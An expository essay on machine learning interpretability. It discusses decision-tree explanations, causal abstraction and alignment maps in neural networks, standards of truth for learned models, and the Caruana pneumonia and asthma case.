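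A model can be simulatable or decomposable without being both. A network of three or four neurons is simulatable with pencil and paper, even if nobody knows what its activations represent. A credit model that adds up 500 clearly labelled weights is decomposable, but a loan officer could not do the sum in her head.

*ML Interpretability* examines why some models are easy to read, and finds that the reasons differ from one kind of model to another. A linear model has the form

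$$f(X) = \beta + w_1X_1 + \dots + w_nX_n.$$

Suppose the hospital replaced its rule with a score of ten points for each admission and one point for each year of age, and flagged every patient who scored above 90. One more admission adds ten points to any patient's score, whatever their age and history, so a nurse needs to work out the effect only once.

By contrast, in the original readmission rule, drawn as a decision tree, an extra admission changes the prediction only for a patient over 70 who has had exactly one. So the nurse can't learn its effect for an 80-year-old by trying it on a 50-year-old. She has to first see how the tree divides all the patients into groups, and then look up the prediction for each group.

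Additive models are in between. They replace each weight with a curve:

$$f(X) = \alpha + f_1(X_1) + \dots + f_n(X_n).$$

The curve for age might be flat up to 60 and steep afterwards, so a birthday would matter more at 80 than at 40. But the effect of a birthday still wouldn't depend on the number of admissions, so the nurse can plot and read each curve separately. If the model includes terms that combine two inputs, she needs a surface for each pair. She can't easily draw a term with three or more inputs.

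The paper finds no mathematical property that all highly readable models share. For instance, linear models are smooth, while the predictions of decision trees jump between values. The only functions that belong to both families are constants, which predict the same number for every input. A single formula is therefore unlikely to measure how understandable a model is, though people have often tried to use size.

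### Size

Rüping offers the number of features and parameters as a rule of thumb for how hard a model is to understand. For a decision tree, we can count the nodes or take the depth, which is the largest number of questions any single case has to go through. He supports this rule with the psychologist George Miller's (1956) finding that people can deal with only seven items at once, plus or minus two.

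Miller's limit is hard to convert into a limit on models, as Rüping recognises, because the number of items in a model depends partly on what the reader knows. A doctor can think of a dozen symptoms of one disease as a single item, while a layperson sees twelve.

How well a person can understand a model also depends on the model's language. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) points out that a decision tree can learn the boundary $y = x$ only by breaking it into many if-then rules, which are about as informative to a person as the weights of a neural network. We can count the if-then rules needed to express "flag patients who had more admissions this year than last year" when both numbers run from 1 to 10.

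An ordinary tree compares one number at a time with a fixed threshold, so each of its paths covers a rectangle of cases. The rule doesn't flag the ten cases in which admissions are the same in both years, and no two of these cases can share a path. For example, a rectangle that contains both (3, 3) and (7, 7) also contains the patient with seven admissions this year and three last year, whom the rule flags. The tree therefore needs at least ten paths for "no". By the same argument, it needs at least nine paths for "yes" to cover the nine patients with exactly one more admission than last year, so it needs at least 19 paths to express a rule that fits in a short sentence.

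A careful person could apply this tree to many patients without a mistake and never notice that it compares two years. The tree would be perfectly comprehensible to her under the definition in terms of errors, but not under de Regt and Dieks's test, since she couldn't anticipate anything about its predictions. I think their test works better here.

Even when the language stays the same, a smaller model isn't always easier to understand. Fürnkranz and colleagues quote Pazzani's complaint in 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible. The evidence since then is mixed. In the mushroom and wine experiment, going from two levels of questions to three, or from three weights to six, didn't significantly change people's accuracy. But all of these models were small, so we can't infer much from the result about a tree with 200 nodes. *ML Interpretability* notes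 that a tree that keeps growing can fit any finite set of data perfectly, and nobody could read a tree like that.

Experts sometimes object to short models. Rüping cites a report by Ivan Bratko (1996) of experts who said that short decision trees were "unnatural" and did not "tell enough", although the trees were more accurate than the experts. These experts may still have understood the trees, because people can know what a model predicts without accepting it. For example, a doctor who expects a diagnosis to mention certain symptoms can follow a tree that leaves them out and still dislike it.

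### Conditions that a prediction does not need

Even a small tree can mislead a reader who follows it correctly. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, analyse a published example that predicts whether someone will read a message in a discussion. The tree has four paths:

| Message | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Long | Skips it |
| Short, starts a new thread | Reads it |
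| Short, follow-up, unknown author | Skips it |
| Short, follow-up, known author | Reads it |

The tree predicts that the person will read a short follow-up by a known author. Being short and by a known author is enough for this prediction, which would have been the same if the message had started a new thread. The natural way to explain the prediction is to read out the message's path through the tree, but the path also lists being a follow-up as a reason for reading the message, when in this tree it can only count against one.

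To make this precise, let $\kappa$ be the function that the tree computes and $v$ the case in question. A set $S$ of features is sufficient for the prediction if fixing those features guarantees it, whatever the others are:

$$\forall x\,\Big[\bigwedge_{i\in S}(x_i = v_i)\ \to\ \kappa(x)=\kappa(v)\Big].$$

The set is irreducible if no smaller set inside it is also sufficient. We can find such a set by identifying what blocks each path to the opposite prediction. In the example, two paths end in "skips it". A short message blocks one and a known author blocks the other, so no other facts are needed.

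The path is correct, since the person does read short follow-ups by known authors. But a reader of the path who assumes that every condition on it matters will wrongly conclude that the person might not have read a new thread.

The readmission rule can cause a similar mistake when it is drawn as a tree that checks admissions first. For a 50-year-old with no admissions, the path has a single condition, "fewer than two admissions", which is enough to keep him off the list. His age is also enough, but the path doesn't include it. If the nurse tells him that two admissions would have put him on the list, she is wrong, because his age would still have kept him off.

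For some rules, every possible decision tree has a path with more answers than its prediction needs. For example, a rule might flag a patient who has any one of ten illnesses. Whatever order the tree asks about them in, one path must have nine "no" answers followed by a "yes", although the "yes" is enough by itself. Izza and colleagues prove that this happens with any number of features, even in the smallest possible tree.

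They also found the problem in practice. One tool designed to produce interpretable trees gave trees with unnecessary conditions on 27 of the 30 datasets they list, even though the trees were limited to six levels of questions. The share of affected paths varied widely, reaching 86% for a dataset about cars. Another program built a tree for tic-tac-toe positions to be as small and accurate as possible, but one of its paths had five conditions and needed only two. Software can remove the unnecessary conditions from a path almost instantly.

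*No silver bullet* (2023) proposes to call a model comprehensible only if a person can find a sufficient and irreducible reason for a prediction by inspecting the model, and argues from these results that decision trees fail this standard. The standard catches failures that counting mistakes would miss, since a person can follow every path correctly and still give the wrong reasons. But the experiments measured unnecessary conditions in models, not how well people spot them. Most people could probably find the unnecessary condition in the tree about messages if asked to look. The five-condition path is harder because checking it means going through eight combinations of the other three features.

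Decision lists, which are rules tried in order until one applies, have a worse problem. Suppose the hospital uses this list: if the patient is under 18, the answer is "no"; otherwise, if the patient has had at least two admissions, it is "yes"; otherwise, it is "no". A 40-year-old with three admissions gets a "yes" from the second rule. But "at least two admissions" is not a sufficient reason, because a ten-year-old with three admissions gets a "no". The reader also has to include that the patient is at least 18, which comes from the earlier rule that didn't apply.

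For long lists, this becomes very difficult. *No silver bullet* proves that deciding whether any change to a case would change a list's prediction is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in the worst case as lists get longer. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) describes the related problem of finding an irreducible reason as generally beyond a human decision-maker. That is fair for a list with hundreds of rules, but these results concern how the work grows with the length of the list, and a nurse can check three rules in a few seconds. Even with hundreds of rules, she could find the prediction for any patient by reading down the list until a rule applied.

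## Finding what the parts of a neural network stand for

A nurse can look up both conditions of the readmission rule in the hospital's file, but no such file exists for the activations inside a neural network. A researcher's claim that a certain activation stands for frailty is therefore a hypothesis she has to test.

Researchers can run any experiment they like on a neural network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that we can measure and change a network's weights and activations with perfect precision, which nobody can do with the weather or a brain. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use this access to look for a simple algorithm that describes how the network works. They risk ending up with a "just-so" story that sounds right but has nothing to do with what happens inside the network.

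### Swapping values between two patients

For a simpler algorithm to be a causal abstraction of a network, the two must give the same outputs, even after corresponding changes to their internal values. This requirement is meant to rule out plausible but unfounded explanations of how the network works.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the idea with a tiny network that computes "and", which is all the readmission rule needs. Let $x_1$ be 1 if a patient had at least two admissions and 0 otherwise, and let $x_2$ be 1 if the patient is over 70 and 0 otherwise. The network has two neurons between input and output, with activations

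$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2,\qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2,$$

and it predicts readmission if $h_1+h_2$ is above 1.8. The sum is 1.88 for a patient who meets both conditions and at most 1.28 for anyone else, so the network always agrees with the rule.

Suppose an algorithm stores the answer to "at least two admissions?" in a variable $V_1$ and the answer to "over 70?" in $V_2$, and outputs "yes" if both are true. A natural guess is that $h_1$ plays the same role as $V_1$, and $h_2$ the same role as $V_2$. To test this, we need a "base" patient who is over 70 with no admissions and a "source" patient who is over 70 with three admissions.

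We run the algorithm on the base patient, but replace $V_1$ with its value for the source patient. Both conditions now hold, so the algorithm outputs "yes". Then we do the same to the network, keeping $h_2$ from the base patient (0.94) and taking $h_1$ from the source patient (0.60). The sum is 1.54, so the network outputs "no", and the guess was wrong. This swap is called an interchange intervention.

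The four kinds of patient make 16 pairs of base and source, and the network's and algorithm's outputs differ only on this one. The *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of interchange interventions with matching outcomes, is 15 out of 16, or 94%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a network that always output "no" would match on 12 of the 16.

The trouble is that each neuron mixes the two conditions. We can unmix them by describing the same state with two new numbers:

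$$y_1 = 0.94h_1 + 0.34h_2,\qquad y_2 = -0.34h_1 + 0.94h_2.$$

Apart from rounding, $y_1$ equals $x_1$ and $y_2$ equals $x_2$. This re-description is an alignment map, here a rotation by 20 degrees. If we translate both patients' states into the new numbers, swap $y_1$, translate back and let the network finish, all 16 outcomes match.

In general, let $h(b)$ and $h(s)$ be the network's internal states for a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, and let $\phi$ be an alignment map, which must be reversible. Part of $\phi(h)$, written $\phi_V(h)$, corresponds to the algorithm's variable $V$, and $\phi_{\text{rest}}(h)$ is everything else. The state after the swap is

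$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi_V(h(s)),\ \phi_{\text{rest}}(h(b))\big).$$

If $N(h')$ is the network's output from that state and $A(b;\,V\leftarrow V(s))$ is the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap, the accuracy is the share of pairs $(b,s)$ for which

$$N(h') = A\big(b;\,V\leftarrow V(s)\big).$$

For an algorithm with several variables, researchers also swap more than one at a time. An accuracy of 100% means that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, at least for the swaps tested.

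Nobody could guess the right rotation in a large network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues find it by gradient descent, keeping the network's weights fixed and adjusting only the rotation to make as many outcomes as possible match. They call this method distributed alignment search.

### Are two pairs alike?

They tried it on a task that psychologists have long used to test abstract reasoning in children and animals. The task is to say whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, either equal within both pairs or different within both. The answer is "yes" for (A, A, B, B), where the objects in each pair are equal, and for (A, B, C, D), where they are different. It is "no" for (A, B, C, C), where only the second pair's objects are equal.

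The obvious algorithm checks whether the left and right pairs are each equal, then compares the two results. Suppose the base input is (A, A, B, B) and the source input is (A, B, C, C). If we replace the base's result for the left pair with the source's, the left pair counts as unequal while the right pair still counts as equal, so the algorithm's answer changes from "yes" to "no".

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network until it did the task perfectly, and looked for this algorithm in each layer. They also looked for two others, one that stores only the result for the left pair and one that stores only what the first object is. Guessing would score about 50%. These are the results for a network with 16 neurons in each layer, when the search could use eight dimensions of the rotated state:

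| What the algorithm stores | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results for both pairs | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Result for the left pair | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| The first object | 52% | 53% | 51% |

The first layer therefore seems to hold both results, but they aren't in separate groups of neurons. The best match Geiger, Wu and colleagues found without a rotation scored only 73%.

Even a perfect score can leave it unclear what a state stands for. In a second experiment, a language model had to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, as "talking to someone in a taxi" implies "talking to someone in a car". The search found a part of the model's state that behaved like a variable for "the first word implies the second" with 100% accuracy. But the researchers could split that part almost perfectly into a record of the first word and a record of the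 second, so the model had stored the two words and not yet the relation between them. The same check on the equality network did not find the first object inside the result for the left pair, which is good evidence that the network had stored the result itself.

### When the map does the work

The definition of causal abstraction allows maps far more complicated than a rotation of the network's state. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a small circuit that shows what can go wrong with such maps.

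The circuit does the same task with two internal values. $D_1$ records whether the left pair is equal. $D_2$ records the final answer, which the circuit computes in one step from all four objects. The output copies $D_2$, and nothing uses $D_1$. The circuit never separately computes whether the right pair is equal, but we can infer it from $D_1$ and $D_2$, since the right pair is equal exactly when they match.

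Suppose we use this as our alignment map. For the input (A, A, B, B), $D_1$ and $D_2$ are both "yes", which the map translates into "left equal, right equal". We swap in "left unequal" from another input and translate back. $D_1$ becomes "no", and since the right pair still counts as equal, $D_2$ must equal $D_1$ and becomes "no" too. The circuit copies $D_2$ and outputs "no", just as the algorithm does. The circuit will match the algorithm every time, although it never compares the results for the two pairs. The map makes that comparison when it computes the new value of $D_2$.

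Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can happen with almost any network. If we allow every reversible alignment map, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network, provided that:

- we could list the possible inputs one by one, as we can with sentences or digital images;
- no two inputs ever put a layer into the same state;
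- in every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it;
- the network's neurons can be divided up to match the order of the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps whose values come from runs on possible inputs, as they do in practice. The second and third conditions suggest why it is true. If every input leaves its own distinct state, a complicated enough map can in effect look up which inputs the values came from and what the algorithm would output. There is always some state that makes the network produce the same output, and the map can put the network in that state.

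These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring numerical rounding, the second holds almost surely for an untrained transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The third may fail for some networks in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

A proof that a map exists doesn't mean that anyone could find it, so they repeated the equality experiment with small reversible neural networks as alignment maps. In the trained network, accuracy no longer dropped from the first layer to the third, so the earlier finding about where the network stores its results depended on the choice of map. In networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, the most complicated map still reached over 80% accuracy.

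The language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the two names repeat in the same order or in reverse. With a complicated map, untrained models of every size reached 100%, so the network was contributing very little to those scores.

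As training went on, simpler maps were enough. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout, even before training began. Maps with one or two layers eventually reached 100%, while rotations came close only at the end. This suggests that the model learned something like the algorithm during training, and that the eight-layer map didn't reveal the change because it scored nearly 100% from the start.

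Geiger, Wu and colleagues had earlier tried their rotations on random networks too. Accuracy stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 numbers in the input. They took these results as a sign that the method can't construct entirely new behaviour out of random structure. The rise in accuracy also shows that even rotations can find spurious matches when there are enough neurons.

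### Rocks, walls and computers

Philosophers had already debated this about ordinary physical objects. In 1988 Putnam argued that a rock implements every computation of a certain simple kind, and in 1992 John Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him. Suppose a traffic light's program goes from green to amber to red. A rock also passes through a series of slightly different physical states. If we call its state at noon "green", its state a minute later "amber" and the next one "red", the rock has run the program. As in Putnam's permutation argument, we can choose whatever mapping gives the result we want.

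David Chalmers replied that a mapping like this ignores causes. The rock's states follow one another in the right order, but a computer would also have moved to the correct next state if it had been in a different state. Chalmers required the physical system to have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation, and the causal relations between them to have the same structure as the computation. Relabelling the rock's history isn't enough to meet this requirement.

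Interchange interventions test what Chalmers asked for by changing one part of the network and checking what follows. But the theorem makes the matches trivial again, because an alignment map can scramble a whole layer before dividing it into parts. These parts belong to our description of the network and may not correspond to separate parts inside it.

We could rule this out by requiring every variable to have its own group of neurons, but then even the trained equality network would fail, with its score of 73%. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore say that a system implements a computation only relative to a suitable class of maps. The disagreement is then about which maps are suitable.

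### Which maps to allow

Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, because they assume that networks store each piece of information along some direction in their activations. A practical reason for this assumption is that every layer starts with a weighted sum, so it can extract a value stored along a direction in a single step. If extracting a value takes a ten-layer map, the next layer probably couldn't use it in the same way.

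Restricting the maps also makes the test somewhat informative again. In the circuit with the unused value $D_1$, no linear map can recover the result for the right pair, because whether $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the same is not a weighted sum of the two.

But the assumption that networks store variables linearly could be false. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store each symbol's identity in the direction of the activations and its position in their size. A rotation could not separate the symbol from its position. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no large pretrained language model that stored a variable of an algorithm nonlinearly. However, most searches had looked only for linear storage, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues ask how much we can learn about the assumption from methods that rely on it.

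Sparse autoencoders rest on the same assumption. They are a popular tool for breaking a network's activations into many candidate features without starting from an algorithm. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) notes that using one commits a researcher to the theory that features are linear and that only a few are active at a time.

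Linear maps can be misleading too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that correctly writes "the keys are" but "the key is". The neuron records whether the subject of the sentence is a man or a woman, but its output connects to nothing, so the model behaves exactly as before. Yet an alignment map can make it look as if the model uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are".

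For example, suppose the extra neuron has the value −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman". Suppose also that another direction controls the verb, and that the model writes "are" when its value is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so the verb value is −1 for both. A 45-degree rotation describes each state by the sum and difference of its two values, apart from a constant factor. For the man, the sum is −4 and the difference is −2. For the woman, the sum is 2. If we give the man's state the woman's sum and keep its own difference, its values become 0 for gender and 2 for the verb, so the model writes "the man are".

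Sutter, Yao and colleagues use the term "parasite feature" for a feature that joins one direction that distinguishes inputs to another that affects the output, although the model never connects the two. They proved that linear maps can produce parasite features under fairly general conditions, and that rotations can do so under stricter ones. They also found parasite features in real models, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

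The researchers' arithmetic example is more worrying than the gender example, which is harmless because nobody would believe it. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units to the tens. If we replace that one with the zero carried in 18 + 11, the answer should drop from 91 to 81. The researchers found a part of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, that could produce this change, so the model appeared to carry the one as people do.

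They then deleted that part from the model's state, and the model's accuracy at addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random parts of the same size left it at 99.1% on average. This is strong evidence that the model hardly uses that part to carry the one, but not proof, because networks can sometimes make up for a missing component.

Deletion tests a condition that matching outcomes leave out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, require three things before they will say that activations represent a property:

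- The activations carry information about the property.
- The network uses that information to do its task.
- The activations can misrepresent the property, so that putting in the wrong ones makes the network treat the input as having a property it lacks.

The parasite features carry information, and swapping them changes the output, but the network doesn't seem to use that information normally. The unused value $D_1$ fails for the same reason. This restriction seems the best justified of them all, because we want to know what a state does for the network, not just what we could do with it.

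The third condition causes a problem when a network matches the equality algorithm except on one input, where it treats two different objects as equal and gives the wrong answer. We would like to say that the network misrepresented the objects, but another algorithm, with that exception written into it, describes the network perfectly without any misrepresentation. Geiger, Harding and Icard observe that to call it a mistake, we have to prefer the slightly less accurate description, perhaps because it is simpler and more useful for prediction.

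Simplicity matters for the map as well, since a complicated map can carry out the algorithm itself. Nobody has a principled way to trade accuracy against complexity. One precaution is to run the same search on an untrained network, and to distrust the result if the search finds an equally accurate map there. Another is to test the map on new kinds of input. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their complicated maps on sentences with names not used in fitting, accuracy was low. An ordinary held-out test, with new sentences but familiar names, had not revealed the problem.

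*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists further safeguards, such as changing several variables at once to catch interactions that single swaps miss. It acknowledges that the safeguards together reduce the problem of contrived maps but do not eliminate it.

### Several descriptions of one network

Even with sensible restrictions, more than one algorithm may fit a network. A larger version of the equality network, with 32 neurons in each layer, scored 99% both for the algorithm that stores two results and for the one that stores only the left result. This is a mild case because the two algorithms don't conflict. A network that stores both results also stores the left one, so the first algorithm is just a more detailed description.

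Researchers often begin by looking for a circuit, a small part of the network responsible for its behaviour on a task, and then try to interpret it. In 2025 Méloux and colleagues found that neither this approach nor starting from an algorithm leads to a unique interpretation. Sun and Toneva (2026) write in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. A researcher who has found one good interpretation therefore can't conclude that it is the only one.

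Sun and Toneva respond by asking an easier question, whether two networks work in the same way, and try to answer it without first describing how either one works. They make altered copies of the first network by changing components that don't affect how it does the task. Then they check whether the second network's internal states resemble those of the copies as closely as the first network's own states do, and repeat the test with the two networks swapped. Networks that are indistinguishable by this measure score near 1.

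The method was tested on networks built to work in known ways. Their task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four designs sorted the list and compared it with the correct order, and two counted to detect repeats. Each design had 100 variants, and networks with the same design got high scores. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting designs and 0.01 between sorting and counting designs.

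They also tried language models on a task like the one about Juana and Kristi. Earlier researchers had found that models in the GPT-2 family use one circuit for this task and models in the Pythia family use another. The average scores were 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. So a researcher who works out how a small Pythia model does the task may be able to apply her interpretation to a Pythia model many times larger.

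The researcher still has to interpret the small network. The method also measures resemblance by how well a linear map turns one network's states into the other's, so it relies on the linear assumption again. Two networks could get a perfect score even if nobody understood either one.

### Suggestive names

The conditions in the readmission rule have names from the start, which seems to make the rule much easier to interpret than a network. Wentworth (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that this advantage is an illusion. His example is a well-known type of diagram in which the season affects both the rain and the sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks easy to interpret, but the mathematics doesn't depend on the names. The same diagram could describe how the season affects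 room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If we replace the names with random strings of letters, the calculation stays the same but the diagram becomes mysterious.

Wentworth accepts that such diagrams were never meant to connect names with things in the world, but he thinks interpretability is about that connection. If someone labels part of a diagram "tree", checking that it reliably tracks trees is no easier than it is for a neuron. He even sees an advantage in networks, because their lack of names accurately reflects how little we know.

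He is right that a name is only a claim. The hospital's column labelled "admissions" may include day visits. But the clerks' records support the names in the readmission rule and the names of the network's inputs. The rule has almost nothing between input and output, while the network may have thousands of activations there that nobody measured. A computer-learned diagram of causes with thousands of unmeasured variables in the middle would be in the same position as the network.

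One reader replied to Wentworth that size also matters. If one method needs five unlabelled parameters to solve a problem and a neural network needs 5,000, the first is easier to interpret. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in practice, and Wentworth's title is closer to the truth. The reader suggested a more modest title, saying that systems built on logic or probability can also be giant inscrutable messes.

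The five-parameter case also shows that Wentworth's idea of interpretability leaves out half of what Rüping meant by understanding. If the variables have random strings for names, we can no longer relate the diagram to the world, but we can still reason about it. We can see that the first variable affects the fifth only through the ones in between, so if we held the fourth fixed, changing the first would make no difference to the fifth. Nobody can reason this way about a large network just by looking at it, even when all its inputs have names.

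## Understanding why a model is true

A researcher could work out exactly how a neural network predicts hospital readmission without learning why patients come back, because all her experiments would be on the network. If the network relied on something that had little to do with patients' health, a perfect interpretation would describe that reliance but explain nothing about the patients.

We also need to define "true". By Tarski's clauses, a single exception makes the readmission rule false, so people who call a learned model true must be using a looser standard, of which there are at least four.

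### Four standards of truth

A model *fits its data* if it makes few mistakes on the examples it learned from. A good fit alone is little evidence that the model is true, because the model may have overfit.

A model *predicts new cases* if it makes few mistakes on further cases from the same source, which a held-out test measures. Such a model can still do poorly on cases from other sources. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) discusses networks that DeGrave and colleagues (2021) trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images, but they relied partly on the small markers that label the left or right side of the body. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers were informative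 only because the positive and negative images came from different places. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

A model *represents real dependencies* if the relations it uses hold among the things it describes and don't just come from how people collected the data. The X-ray networks failed this standard. The readmission rule would fail it too if clerks had entered every booked return visit as an extra admission, since the count would then predict returns only because it already included them. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, calls such errors shortcuts. They are hard to anticipate because people often can't describe what a network relies on in familiar concepts.

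A model is *causal* if changing the variables in it would change the outcome. Grey hair is probably associated with readmission because both are more common in old people, but dyeing patients' hair wouldn't reduce readmissions. $R$ depends on $X$ if $P(R \mid X = x)$ varies with $x$, and $X$ has a causal effect on $R$ if $P(R \mid do(X = x))$ varies with $x$, where $do(X = x)$ means that somebody sets $X$ to $x$. Most learned models contain no causal claim, so a manager who reads the readmission rule as "repeated admissions make people ill" has added one.

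A model can meet one standard and fail another, even one that seems easier. Smoking causes lung cancer, but a model that predicted lung cancer for every smoker would be wrong about most of them.

### What 60 mistakes in 500 can establish

The hospital can find out how well its rule predicts new cases without knowing anything else about it. Let $\hat L(h)$ be the rule's error rate on $n$ held-out patients and $L(h)$ its true error rate. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how often the two can be far apart:

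$$P\big(|\hat L(h)-L(h)|\ge \varepsilon\big)\ \le\ 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

If we set the right-hand side to 5% and $n$ to 500, the margin is

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times 500}}\approx 0.061.$$

The rule made 60 mistakes in 500, or 12%, so with 95% confidence its true error rate is between 5.9% and 18.1%. This confidence level means that if the hospital repeated the procedure with many fresh samples, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

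We can use this interval to check the earlier comparisons with always predicting "no readmission". For the Australian patients, that policy's error rate of 19.1% is just outside the interval, so the rule almost certainly does better. For stroke patients, the policy's error rate of about one in eight is well inside, so the test doesn't show whether the rule does better. Hoeffding's margin is cautious because it holds for any true error rate. The usual approximation based on the observed 12% gives a margin of about 2.8 points. With either method, halving the margin requires four times as many patients.

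The calculation doesn't use admissions or age, so it would give the same margin for a network with a billion weights, or for a rule based on the patient's surname, if either made 60 mistakes. It assumes that the cases are independent. They may not be, and this is a real risk with readmissions, because the same person can appear in the records several times. It also assumes that future patients come from the same source as these 500 and that the hospital didn't use the 500 to choose the rule. Picking the best of many candidates on them would require a wider margin.

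A larger test would narrow the interval, but it still wouldn't tell the hospital why its patients return.

### Trusting a model without understanding it

For many purposes, knowing that a model is accurate may be enough. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this view to computer simulations in 2018 and called the result computational reliabilism. They pointed to four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable: checks of the program and its results, agreement between results under varied assumptions, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement. Scientists can gather all four without following every step of the computation. Durán later extended the approach to machine learning.

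Scientists already trust instruments in this way. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites the philosopher Ian Hacking's discussion of microscopes to argue that people can establish trust in a method without understanding how it works. In 2019 the ethicist Alex John London made a similar argument about medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without being sure why it works. London concluded that tested accuracy can matter more than an explanation when knowledge of causes is incomplete.

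The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a drug trial involves an intervention and a held-out test on hospital records does not. Researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others, so a good trial shows that the drug makes a difference. The held-out test supports trust in the model's predictions as long as the hospital carries on as before, but acting on the predictions may change what the hospital does.

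Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people mostly want interpretability as a means to other goals, and that they should pursue those goals directly. For example, anyone who worries that a model discriminates against a group can compare its error rates across groups without examining how it works inside. In *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of the philosophical literature, Beisbart and Räz (2022) call this argument too hasty, because interpretability may be valuable in itself or may be a means to many different goals, as money is in daily life.

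The comparison with money fits because people keep money partly for needs they can't foresee. Krishnan's direct tests work for problems somebody has already thought of. The X-ray networks passed the obvious test, and researchers knew to test them with swapped markers only after looking at what the networks relied on. A medical project in the 1990s faced the same difficulty before using its models on patients.

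### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

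Another method in the comparison produced readable rules, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. The rule is easy to understand but would astonish most doctors. It reflected a real pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In *Transparent ML*, a set of slides about the case, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

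A held-out test could not have exposed the problem, because the held-out patients had received the same care. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose 1,000 asthmatics catch pneumonia. Of these, 900 go to intensive care, where 5% die, and 100 stay at home, where 30% die. There are 45 + 30 = 75 deaths, or 7.5%. About 11% of all the patients in the real dataset that Caruana and colleagues analysed died, so a model that gives asthmatics a low risk of 7.5% is accurate. But if the hospital treats all 1,000 at home because their risk looks low, about 300 will die. In symbols,

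$$P(\text{death}\mid \text{asthma}) = 0.075,\qquad P(\text{death}\mid \text{asthma},\ do(\text{home})) = 0.30.$$

Even 300 may be too few, since doctors probably kept only the mildest cases at home.

The asthma rule therefore fits its data, predicts new cases and represents a real dependence. It is true on one causal reading, because asthma led to intensive care, which saved lives. But it is false if we read it as saying that asthma itself protects people from pneumonia. A doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs to know what asthma does when the care stays the same, and the rule is dangerously wrong about that.

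The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma column, but they decided against using the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, so a network might have learned to send them home. They chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could find the weight on asthma and change it.

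Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with a few terms for pairs of inputs on records of 14,199 patients from the project. It reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It learned the asthma pattern again and also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. It predicted lower risk for patients whose doctors hadn't ordered a certain blood test too, which suggests that its predictions partly reflected the doctors' judgement of who looked healthy.

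The researchers now believe that the old neural network had also learned dangerous patterns about chest pain and heart disease, according to the abstract of a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based method had found no rules about them. This is good evidence that the researchers' caution was justified.

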